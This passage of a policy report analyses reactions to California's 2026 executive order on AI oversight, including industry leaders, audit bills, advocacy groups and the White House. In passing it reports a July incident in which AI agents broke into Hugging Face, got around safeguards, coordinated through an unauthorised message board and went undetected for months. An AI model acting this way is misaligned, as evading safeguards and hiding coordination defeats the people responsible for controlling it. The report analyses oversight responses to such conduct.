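Other leaders disagreed or attached conditions. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, an AP article published on 16 September, gathered their positions, which differed most on who should be responsible for safety:

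| Leader | Slower development? | Who should be responsible for safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Yes | Companies and outside evaluators, with governments making the evaluators compulsory |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Yes, without stopping | Companies working together, under mandatory national rules |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX and xAI | Yes | Competitors, who would test each other's models |
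| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Yes, with details to settle | A standards body, probably funded by the industry |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Welcomes "deliberate pacing" | A broad group of companies, countries and academics |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Rejects a coordinated slowdown | Each company |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Rejects the push to slow down | Each company, guided by the market |

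Altman supported a fairly modest slowdown. He expected progress to remain rapid but thought it "should be slower than it otherwise could be", because safety work such as monitoring has significant costs. He added that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness. Outsiders would find it difficult to check whether OpenAI had slowed down, since they cannot observe how fast the company would have gone otherwise.

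Musk supported SB 1047 in 2024, but he doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was fit for release. In an interview with The Economist in the summer of 2026, he suggested giving competitors a week or two to examine each new model, since they would have an incentive to keep each other honest. Competitors have the expertise, but they also have an interest in delaying a rival's product, and all of them would suffer if close inspection became the norm.

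Hassabis had proposed his standards body earlier in the year. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. It would develop tests in areas relevant to national security, and he thought it would probably need industry money to hire top specialists and pay for computing power.

Nadella liked the idea of embedded evaluators but said the effort "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". His colleague Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, shared the aim of developing advanced AI safely but objected to treating models as if they were human, which he thought made the risks worse. He singled out Anthropic's Claude.

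Zuckerberg argued that every company already had the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely, and faced "significant liability" if they caused harm. Huang made a similar argument about market forces, saying "we don't need any new laws, we don't need new regulations". Both believed that a company that cares about its customers and its legal bills will slow down when it needs to.

Coxon and the signatories of the July statement thought competition pushed companies the other way. The Hugging Face incident partly supports their view, because OpenAI had all the incentives Zuckerberg described and still lost control of its models. But the incident does not show that a coordinated slowdown would have prevented the break-in. Better containment during testing, which a company can arrange by itself, might have been enough.

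Huang also has a clear commercial interest, since Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. Amodei and Altman had their own interests, as their critics quickly pointed out.

### Support for federal and state rules

A few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called in a post for mandatory national safety requirements, according to Huamani. These would include common tests and independent assessments, clear rules on reporting incidents, stronger cybersecurity and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement. OpenAI also wanted countries to take compatible approaches to deciding when AI companies must slow or stop their work, even if this meant that models improved more slowly.

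The same post said OpenAI would continue to support state legislation that "strengthens the broader AI safety ecosystem". This was a considerable change from August 2024, when the company told Wiener that the federal government should set the rules for frontier models. But the wording lets OpenAI decide which state laws qualify, so the company could support SB 813's voluntary audit programme and still oppose a law requiring audits or a kill switch.

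OpenAI had already published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June, according to Khan (2026) in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. The blueprint proposed what OpenAI called "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. California could influence the whole country under this approach, but it could go further than the federal standard only as far as Congress allowed.

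Among the other leaders, only Huang took a position that clearly covered state law, because he rejected new laws of any kind. Amodei called for governments to make evaluators compulsory without specifying which governments. Musk, Hassabis and Nadella endorsed the general direction of Amodei's essay or parts of it, but it is unclear from this whether they wanted California to act. None of the endorsements mentioned a kill switch.

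In the order's preamble, Newsom fairly cited alarm within the industry as a reason for the order. But Amodei's essay and the replies to it do not support all four of the proposals Newsom asked officials to study.

### Accusations of self-interest

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official who is influential in Silicon Valley, answered Amodei on the night the essay appeared. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, it would show that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often to the disadvantage of competitors.

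Amodei argued that companies face a collective problem, because one that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. This made Sacks's test harsher than it looked, since a company could refuse to slow down alone and still want everyone to slow down together. A company with no intention of ever slowing down would also refuse, so outsiders cannot tell from the refusal alone whether a company sincerely wants a collective slowdown.

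Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a more detailed case the day before Newsom signed the order. He thought Amodei's concern was sincere but came second to his commercial ambitions. Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. According to Karpf, all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was asking the government to make its rivals do the testing and auditing it already did. Trent put this more bluntly, writing that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat".

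The critics can point to Amodei's essay, which said that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A slowdown that keeps companies in their current order benefits whichever one is ahead. But this does not make it a bad policy, and Altman and Musk, whose companies were competing with Anthropic, also supported it.

Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is more damaging because it holds even if everyone involved is sincere. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei had cited as a precedent, work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has no such backing. Karpf also asked who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expected that evaluators earning a fifth as much as the employees beside them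 would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and that the money to match those employees' pay would come from people deeply invested in the company.

He quoted another critic, SE Gyges, who argued that METR was too small and too dependent to be a meaningful check. Gyges wrote that METR had no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

California's proposal to make embedded verifiers compulsory would address part of this objection, since companies could no longer send them away at will. It would do less about pay and later job offers, since SB 813 lets companies pay their verifiers and AB 1405 bans job moves only during the audit. Karpf preferred that the government enforce existing law more aggressively. He cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who had said the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

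In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) explained how he thought a company could lead in AI and still make the whole industry safer. He wrote that Anthropic's strategy was to show that responsible practices were possible and to spread them through competition for staff and customers. He said this strategy did not mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", and that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

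Amodei wrote that the strategy works best for the leading company, but acknowledged that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Outsiders cannot easily measure whether Anthropic's influence on its rivals makes up for this acceleration.

OpenAI faced questions about its own conduct after it fired three employees who worked on safety and alignment. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had coined the term "pacing". The three denied being the source of a leak to the press and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They acknowledged that other versions of events were circulating. Even so, outside evaluators depend partly on employees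 who will talk to them frankly, so fear of dismissal could weaken the oversight Altman had promised.

### What the companies had done by December

Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the time Amodei published his second essay. He added that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, issued that autumn, had called for similar steps across the industry.

Amodei also outlined a possible law on frontier AI. It would require companies to assess risks, test and audit their models, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also limit the speed of AI development, both to prevent full recursive self-improvement and to pace frontier work more generally. He cited SB 53 in connection with the risk assessment rules. By November, he was openly calling for legislation on two of the most demanding measures Newsom had asked officials to study, audits and embedded evaluators. His five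 principles did not include a kill switch.

Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserted, without really arguing for it, that AI would turn out well if everyone did their job. Amodei described Anthropic's measures as first steps that it hoped to formalise over time, so the company could still change them.

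In September, OpenAI took its most concrete step by delaying the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). Altman also told employees the company was considering slower development. In an interview with Fortune, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Delaying Astra had a commercial cost, but it affected only one product. A company can postpone a launch while its researchers continue at full speed, and the July incident showed that a model can do harm before it goes on sale.

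## What AI companies and their trade groups said about the order

We found no statement about the order from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft or SpaceX's AI division between 18 September 2026, when Newsom signed it, and 17 November, the day before he released the recommendations. We also found none from the main technology trade groups, leading investors or the AI industry's political action committees. Some of them may have commented on social media, in newsletters or in letters to the state, so we can't infer much about their views from this.

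The legislative record on SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws whose start dates the order moved up, is firmer evidence of companies' and trade groups' views. They registered positions on both bills, in some cases only weeks before the order. Their arguments are relevant to two of Newsom's four proposals, the embedded verifiers and the independent checks on safety documents. Neither bill required a kill switch or changed what incidents companies must report, so the record doesn't show anyone's position on those two proposals.

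### The six developers

The companies probably had little to gain by speaking up. The order did not bind them, and the governor's announcement five days later still described the verifiers and the kill switch as proposals under consideration. Some of their leaders had just called for outside checks, so objecting to a study of such checks would have been awkward. Endorsing the study could have committed a company to inspections whose terms nobody had written yet.

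In their reports on the order, Kuang and Ruskin (2026) fell back on the leaders' earlier responses to Dario Amodei's call for slower development. Ruskin's article, *Newsom Orders Formation of State AI Panel to Study 'Kill Switch' Options*, was written for the San Francisco news site SFist.

Of the six developers, Anthropic had done the most to support mandatory outside checks. It formally backed AB 1405 in August, and six days before the order, Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators.

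OpenAI had publicly supported an Illinois bill that would require yearly outside audits, according to a July 2026 analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But OpenAI was not registered as a supporter or opponent of SB 813 on 1 July or of AB 1405 in late August.

Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX were not on those lists either, so the only indication of their views is general remarks their leaders made before the order. Of these, Mark Zuckerberg's view that each company should be responsible for its own safety is the hardest to reconcile with verifiers chosen by the state.

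Companies can lobby on a measure without registering a position on it. In April, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as "highly involved" in California bills and ballot initiatives, often alongside online safety groups and with mixed results.

### Who supported and opposed the audit bills

Each time legislative staff analyse a bill, they list the groups that have registered a position on it. The table combines these lists from four sources: the Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2025 analysis of SB 813, the Assembly committee's July 2026 analysis of the same bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 2025 analysis of AB 1405, and the Senate floor analyses of AB 1405 that CalMatters reproduces.

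| Bill and date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, April 2025 | Fathom (the bill's sponsor) and 21 individuals | California Chamber of Commerce, California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), Chamber of Progress, Children's Advocacy Institute, Consumer Attorneys of California, TechEquity Action, TechNet |
| SB 813, 1 July 2026 | Alliance for Secure AI, Children Now, Eticas, Fathom, Little Hoover Commission, Meridian Governance, Mothers Against Media Addiction, Oakland Privacy, Omidyar Network, Transparency Coalition.ai and four academics; Encode and the Secure AI Project if amended | TechNet, Valley Industry and Commerce Association; California Chamber of Commerce unless amended |
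| AB 1405, 2025 | CITED, Oakland Privacy, Transparency Coalition.ai | None, though the Business Software Alliance (BSA) sent a letter of concern |
| AB 1405, late August 2026 | A-LIGN, Anthropic, CITED, Common Sense Media, Fathom, Oakland Privacy, Omidyar Network, TechEquity Action, Transparency Coalition.ai | BSA, California Chamber of Commerce, Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), TechCA, TechNet |

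TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed both AB 1405 and SB 813. CCIA opposed AB 1405, and Chamber of Progress opposed the first version of SB 813 but does not appear on the later lists. NetChoice, the large venture capital firms and political action committees are on none of the lists. The committees' absence is unsurprising because they mainly spend money on elections.

Anthropic joined the supporters of AB 1405 very late. Senate staff did not list it as a supporter on the morning of 26 August, but did so the following evening. On 25 August, senators had amended the bill to create a public registry and bar unregistered auditors from doing covered audits. Anthropic may have supported the bill because of these amendments, though the staff analyses give no reason.

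The trade groups had little effect on the final votes. On 30 August, SB 813 passed the Assembly by 67 to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). An earlier version had passed the Senate by 31 to 7. Before the final votes, lawmakers removed some provisions that groups had objected to, so some opponents may have dropped their objections after July.

The industry's critics had less success with compulsory audits. Despite many attempts, California had enacted no bill requiring independent audits of AI systems by July 2026. A bill on AI in health care, a law on companion chatbots and SB 53 all lost their audit requirements as they moved through the Legislature.

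### Whether auditors were ready

BSA's main objection to compulsory audits was that AI auditing barely existed as a profession. It wrote that the field lacked comprehensive standards, a framework for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, TechCA and CCIA made the same argument in a joint letter opposing AB 1405, calling the field "virtually non-existent".

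The Assembly committee thought earlier audit bills might have failed mainly because there were no rules on who could audit, what standards auditors should use and how to keep them independent. SB 813 and AB 1405 were meant to provide some of those rules, but most of the same trade groups opposed one or both.

BSA was consistently worried about any law that would create an auditing regime for private-sector AI, and preferred impact assessments. Companies usually carry out impact assessments themselves, so these would not have provided the outside checks that Newsom wanted his officials to study.

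The shortage of auditors was real, but waiting might not end it. Auditing firms have little reason to train specialists until they have customers, and a voluntary programme does not guarantee them any. A law could set a date for compulsory audits far enough ahead for firms to prepare. The objection about the shortage would be strongest if lawmakers made audits compulsory immediately.

The July version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to set standards for AI in fields as different as health care, finance and transport. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven people could not have the necessary expertise, and that the bill did not make clear whether the commission had to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure, which includes public comment and court review.

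The committee took both points seriously and suggested more staff or specialised working groups, and a link to the normal procedure. The final law dropped the commission, gave the job to the Government Operations Agency and required working groups. The chamber's point about expertise would carry less weight against Newsom's proposals, which cover only large frontier developers, because a verifier who inspects a handful of AI laboratories does not need to know how every hospital and bank uses AI.

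### Independence and trade secrets

In their joint letter, the four trade groups argued that auditors should be certified professionals, not just people from outside the company. They wanted auditors to face legal and reputational consequences for misconduct and to follow clear standards that courts and shareholders could rely on. AB 1405 partly met this demand by requiring registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards and keep records for at least ten years, and by allowing the state to remove them from the registry after giving them notice and a chance to respond.

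The law exempts accountants licensed in California from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This fits the trade groups' preference for an established profession, but having an accounting licence does not mean someone can test a frontier model.

The trade groups also wanted auditors to have a duty of confidentiality covering proprietary information, trade secrets, "shareholder interests and other business information", unless the law required disclosure. Trade secrets deserve protection, since an embedded verifier could see training methods worth billions of dollars to a competitor. But "shareholder interests" is much broader. Poor safety test results could hurt a company's share price, so an auditor bound by this duty might have to withhold the information the public most needs.

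SB 813's exception for verifiers' annual reports is narrower, covering trade secrets and security-sensitive details. Newsom's order did not specify how much of their findings embedded verifiers would publish.

### Cost and conflicting rules

BSA complained in 2025 that audits were expensive. The analyses include no estimate of what an audit would cost a company, only of what AB 1405 would cost the state. The Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on the website, staff and handling of complaints. Registration fees could recover some of that from auditors, who would presumably pass it on to their clients.

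Cost is a reasonable objection for a small business that might need an audit of its hiring software, but it is less persuasive for a frontier developer. The Illinois bill, for example, covers only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Many of the trade groups' arguments were about AI in business generally, and the groups would need different arguments to oppose audits of only the largest laboratories.

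TechNet worried more about conflicting rules. It pointed to similar but separate plans in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that if several states wrote their own detailed standards, developers could face technically incompatible "best practices". The committee tried to limit the problem with amendments that told the commission to align its standards with existing ones and accept reports prepared for similar requirements, where practicable.

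TechNet also claimed that SB 813 would duplicate audit rules for frontier models that lawmakers were negotiating in two other California bills, SB 1119 and AB 2023. That was misleading, because the committee described both as safety bills for companion chatbots. The same model may run a chatbot and do other work, but checking whether a chatbot protects its users is different from checking whether a developer can control the model.

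Congress was considering a similar system. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large frontier developers to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation twice a year and give it unredacted records. A single national system would address TechNet's complaint about conflicting state rules, but the checks would still be compulsory.

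### Legal protection for audited companies

The first version of SB 813 would have let developers seek certification for their AI models and applications from private bodies approved by the attorney general. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, its developer could have used the certificate as a defence in court, unless the developer had acted intentionally.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis illustrated the danger with a hypothetical company that buys a certified AI application for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. The committee's staff read the bill to mean that if one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the developer or the car company liable. The staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

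Consumer Attorneys of California argued that the defence was harmful and also unnecessary, because courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, and a developer could present a meaningful certificate as evidence. CITED and two allied groups objected to giving private bodies a public job, and suspected that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, might be the only organisation in the country able to qualify.

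Lawmakers weakened the protection in stages. They first replaced the defence with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence. The final law treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive, which is close to what the consumer attorneys said courts could already do. By July 2026, the consumer attorneys, CITED and its allies no longer appeared among SB 813's opponents.

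The promise of fewer lawsuits did not win over the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet or Chamber of Progress, which all opposed the bill when it offered the strongest legal protection. TechNet argued at the time that California should rely on established standards bodies and that industry might have too little say. No frontier developer registered support for that version.

The weaker protection also affects the choice Newsom asked his officials to study. A developer that volunteers for an audit under SB 813 reveals its problems to an outsider and gains only evidence for a possible lawsuit. Some will volunteer anyway, to reassure customers or because they believe in audits. Developers with the most to hide have little reason to volunteer, which is a good argument for making audits compulsory.

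### Voluntary checks and legal duties at Anthropic

Anthropic moved from supporting outside evaluation in principle to asking for a law, according to its published documents. In March 2024, it wrote that it expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement for widely deploying AI models. But it thought nobody yet knew what the right standards were, and wanted industry, government and academics to try out a system first.

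By June 2026, Amodei thought it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". He wanted qualified third parties to test the most powerful models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He compared this system to the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of aircraft. If a model failed the tests, he wanted its release "blocked or reversed".

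Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside the essay, which the Assembly committee quotes at length. The framework would require developers to start working regularly with at least one independent evaluator within six months of a law taking effect. The evaluator would have access to the unredacted risk report and the company's most capable models, and could question the company. It would then say in a published review whether it disagreed with the company's main claims and whether the company had redacted too much.

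Anthropic would bar evaluators from disclosing confidential information, such as a model's architecture, but would generally let them publish anything else, including about a developer's conduct during the review. The trade groups wanted a duty of confidentiality, which is considerably more restrictive. Anthropic also suggested government or pooled funding so that evaluators would not depend financially on any single developer, whereas SB 813 allows the audited company to pay.

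The framework closely matches Newsom's proposal for independent checks on safety documents. Amodei's September essay went further than the framework by calling for evaluators to work inside the company, and he wanted governments to require this. The power to reverse a release resembles a kill switch in that both take a dangerous model out of use, but it would not necessarily stop a model that escapes during testing.

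Anthropic was asking governments to require roughly the outside evaluation it had agreed to voluntarily. The documents don't make it entirely clear whether it wanted states to require this, because Amodei based his proposal on a federal agency. Supporting AB 1405 committed Anthropic to very little, since the bill puts duties on auditors and none on developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported an Illinois bill, SB 315, that would require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year, give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and publish a summary of the findings. State officials could read the full report. The legislature had passed the bill by July 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it.

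Two of the six developers had therefore accepted a compulsory audit under state law before Newsom asked for advice on one. The Illinois auditor would check each year whether a company had followed the law and its own safety framework. Verifiers based inside a laboratory could watch tests as they happened, which is much more intrusive. OpenAI had voluntarily promised evaluators that kind of access, but its support for the Illinois bill did not commit it to accepting a legal duty to provide it.

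## What safety advocates and civil liberties groups said about the order

On the day Newsom signed the order, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a San Francisco nonprofit that defends civil liberties online, welcomed it as the start of a public conversation about AI. Three weeks later, a leader of Stop AI, a grassroots group that tries to disrupt AI development, argued that a kill switch was the wrong remedy. State Senator Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, had called for a slowdown two weeks before the order.

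This report does not establish how Encode, Economic Security California Action, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, or labour and child-safety groups responded to the order. They may have commented on it.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation and present harms

In *EFF Statement on California Governor's Executive Order on AI* (2026), Alajaji, Noble and colleagues wrote that ordinary Californians felt "real anxiety" about the risks of AI. They welcomed the order as a way for the state to lead a "much-needed dialogue" about those concerns.

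They had a reservation about which risks deserved attention first, writing that the most immediate concerns "are not about sci-fi scenarios concerning rogue super-intelligence". They pointed to biased decisions that algorithms already make, including in employment. For example, software that ranks job applicants can repeat the prejudices behind the past hiring decisions it was trained on.

The four proposals Newsom asked officials to study would do little about problems such as hiring software that treats applicants unfairly. They are aimed at frontier developers, while a hiring tool may come from a much smaller company. A kill switch would not help, because nobody would shut down a frontier model over one employer's software.

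A less discussed part of the order is closer to EFF's concern. It moves up the timeline for the public registry of AI auditors under AB 1405. Their audits could cover compliance with workplace discrimination laws, but no company has to commission one.

EFF's phrase about science fiction fits some of that month's warnings, such as Jacob Coxon's about human extinction, better than it fits the incidents Newsom cited. About 700 AI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, according to *Gavin Newsom’s executive order increases AI oversight, proposes ‘kill switch’* (2026), an article in UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin. The agents did not need to be superintelligent to break into the company. Still, EFF could be right about which harms are more urgent. The attack did limited damage, whereas biased software may affect job applicants every day. The case for acting on loss of control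 depends more on what future models might do.

Representative Zoe Lofgren made a similar complaint in 2024, when she opposed SB 1047 and said it paid too little attention to existing problems such as discrimination. EFF, however, welcomed the order. A study that seems to have the wrong priorities is easier to welcome than a law that does, because the study's priorities can still change.

California acted on children's safety as well as catastrophic risk. On 10 September, eight days before the order, Newsom signed 13 bills meant to protect children from technology, according to a photo caption in Kuang's article. Several child-safety groups had also supported SB 813 or AB 1405, so they evidently saw some value in AI audits. These facts don't show whether discrimination by algorithms got the attention EFF wanted.

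Sanford Williams, a lecturer at UCLA's law school, told the Daily Bruin that a kill switch was a promising step and might limit the damage from new technology. He also thought AI threatened schoolchildren's critical thinking and put people without fast internet or suitable devices at a disadvantage. He wanted Newsom and other leaders to take feedback from everyone with a stake in the rules, especially students. He also firmly supported federal regulation.

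### Stop AI and the case for an injunction

On 17 September, the day before Newsom signed the order, campaigners held a "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco. Ruskin reported that it coincided with the last day of Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference. The march was not a response to the order, but it shows some campaigners already wanted more than audits.

Valerie Sizemore, a co-leader of Stop AI, told the Daily Bruin that the kill switch did not address the specific threats from AI and focused on vague risks of an AI takeover. Her criticism applies more to the kill switch, which the order left undefined, than to Newsom's reasons for the order. He cited actual hacking by AI agents and apparent attempts to make bioweapons.

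She also objected that people depend on AI too heavily to notice when it becomes dangerous. She told the Daily Bruin that nobody would "ever think that they need the kill switch", even in a real emergency. Newsom's preamble partly supports her point by describing misconduct by AI agents that went undetected for months. Embedded verifiers might notice more, and the state would learn more of what companies find through wider incident reporting, but neither measure would guarantee that a company stopped a profitable model in time.

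Sizemore wanted California to follow Florida and go to court, seeking an injunction to prevent the development of new AI models without independent safety guardrails. On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, alleging that the company had failed to assess and publicise the risks of ChatGPT.

Newsom's order did not bind companies, but an injunction would bind a company as soon as a judge granted it. To get one, the state would have to persuade the judge that it had grounds under existing law, and an injunction against one developer would not automatically bind its competitors. Californians also elect their attorney general separately from the governor, so the decision to sue would not normally be Newsom's.

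SB 1047 would have made Sizemore's approach easier by letting the attorney general seek an injunction against a developer that broke the bill's safety rules, even if nobody had yet been harmed. The order revived the bill's ideas about audits and shutdown, but none of the four proposals Newsom listed included the power to seek such injunctions.

### Scott Wiener before the order

We found no statement by Wiener about the order, though he may have made one. His positions from earlier in September show what he wanted, but not whether he thought the order was good enough.

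On 4 September, Senator Scott Wiener's office (2026), in *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, announced a joint appeal to the leading AI companies. Wiener wrote it with New York State Assembly member Alex Bores and Illinois state representative Daniel Didech, who had each written AI safety laws in their own states. State senators Andrew Gounardes of New York and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois also signed.

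The lawmakers asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which would slow the development of more powerful models until safety research caught up. Third parties would verify compliance. The lawmakers were reacting to new reports about the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents had got around safeguards and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. They called the attack "a warning shot to us all". That week, OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity capabilities.

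Amodei proposed something similar eight days later. Both plans relied on competitors agreeing to slow down, which raised the antitrust problem. The lawmakers said their agreement would not replace action by states, the federal government or other countries. They wanted companies to act at once because governments were still catching up. Wiener therefore treated a voluntary agreement as an addition to binding law.

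He was also unhappy with SB 53, California's existing AI safety law. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), published by the news site Mission Local on 9 September, reported that the state had judged the Hugging Face attack to fall below the law's reporting threshold. Wiener thought Newsom was wrong to veto SB 1047 and sign the narrower SB 53.

The state's reading of SB 53 is a good reason to change the definition of a reportable incident. But the attack might not have been reportable under SB 1047 either, since that bill covered a model acting on its own only if this raised the risk of a critical harm.

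### The advisers Newsom appointed

The four people Newsom appointed to advise on the recommendations all praised the project in the governor's 23 September press release. They had just agreed to help carry out the order, and his office published their comments to promote it, so their praise is weak evidence of what independent experts thought.

Alondra Nelson offered the clearest defence of a study, writing in the Governor of California's release that the order asked the right questions: "not whether to govern AI, but how". On this view, California had already decided to regulate and needed to work out the details. But officials were also to assess whether the four proposals were feasible and likely to work, so they could advise against any of them.

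Jason Goldman thought one of the hardest questions was who should verify an AI company's safety claims. He saw the order as an example of democratic oversight of a powerful industry. Rob Reich argued that innovation and safety "go hand in hand" in a responsible market, and that people had to trust AI before they could get its full benefits. Gillian Hadfield said she was glad to help quickly. None of them said whether the Legislature should act before they finished their work.

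### Whether a study was progress or delay

Supporters of binding rules could see the order as a step towards them or as a way to delay them. The EFF statement is closer to the first view and Sizemore's comments are closer to the second, although neither EFF nor Sizemore discussed the legislative timetable. That timetable and California's recent history provide good arguments for both views.

One argument for the order is that Newsom could not create a kill switch requirement by himself. The Legislature's deadline for passing most bills in 2026 was 31 August, so by the time he signed the order, new rules would have required a special session or a wait until the next Legislature met in December. Officials had 59 days to produce their recommendations, which would be ready in time for either, so the study would cause little delay.

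California had also recently based a law on a study. Senator Scott Wiener used the recommendations of Newsom's 2024 expert group when he expanded SB 53 in July 2025, according to his office's 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The release credits the experts with a "trust, but verify" approach.

But SB 53, the law that came out of that process, was much weaker than the bill Newsom had vetoed. It had no shutdown requirement and, despite the principle of "trust, but verify", no compulsory outside audits. The tech industry had lobbied to weaken it before it passed, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) in the San Francisco Public Press. A critic of the 2026 order could reasonably fear that another study would give companies another chance to remove the parts they disliked.

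The earlier delay mattered because yearly audits under SB 1047 would have begun on 1 January 2026, more than six months before the Hugging Face attack. Nobody can know whether an audit would have prevented the attack, but it would have given an outsider a chance to examine OpenAI's precautions first.

The Daily Bruin counted four earlier executive orders on AI that Newsom had issued since 2023, which told the state government to study the technology. Other states had gone further, and by early September Illinois had passed what Senator Scott Wiener's office described as the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. California could therefore draw on the Illinois law as well as the text of SB 1047.

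How much any delay matters depends partly on how fast AI is becoming more dangerous. Even a fairly quick law could arrive too late if Amodei was right that AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. But Ajwang Rading, a public policy lecturer at UCLA, told the Daily Bruin that governments and companies still had time to introduce safety measures, and that the industry had a "window of opportunity" to slow down and think, which would make it sensible to spend two months on better rules.

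The case for a study also varies among the four proposals. It is weakest for incident reporting, because companies already had a system for reporting incidents and the state already knew that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack. Lawmakers could have widened the law's definition of an incident without two months of advice. Officials had more to work out about embedded verifiers, including who would qualify and what they could publish. But Illinois had shown that a state could require less intrusive yearly audits in the meantime.

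A study made the most sense for the kill switch, which Newsom had not defined. SB 1047's switch would not have covered stolen or escaped copies of a model, so lawmakers who wanted one that did needed to find out whether anyone could build it.

At the start of December, after the recommendations came out, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom planned another order, which he could issue without waiting for the Legislature. It would let agencies start preparing for AI safety laws before lawmakers had passed them. That could shorten the wait for new rules once they became law, but the Legislature would still have to pass them.

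## Objections from the White House and doubts that a kill switch would work

President Trump rejected calls for slower AI development on 13 September, the day after Dario Amodei's essay appeared and five days before Newsom signed the order. He told reporters at his golf resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also blamed "negative forces" for warning about things he said would not happen (NPR, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

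Trump went further on social media the next day. He wrote that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "a HOAX" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. These posts appear in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

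He argued mainly that limits on AI would let China overtake the United States. Amodei had accepted part of this when he wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead. They disagreed about whether AI was dangerous enough to justify giving up any of that lead.

Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. This is in tension with the view of his former official David Sacks, who suspected that these leaders wanted regulation because it would help them against competitors. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) found both views among Trump and his allies, who dismissed the warnings as overblown or self-serving.

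We found no statement about the order itself from the White House or members of Congress before the governor released the recommendations on 18 November. Trump's posts suggest he would have opposed a state kill switch law. But he did not object to every government intervention, since in the same posts he took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

### The free-market case against state rules

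On the day Newsom signed the order, Charles (2026) incorrectly wrote in *Gavin Newsom Mandates AI 'Kill Switch' While Bashing Trump*, on the conservative site Townhall, that the order required leading AI companies to create a kill switch.

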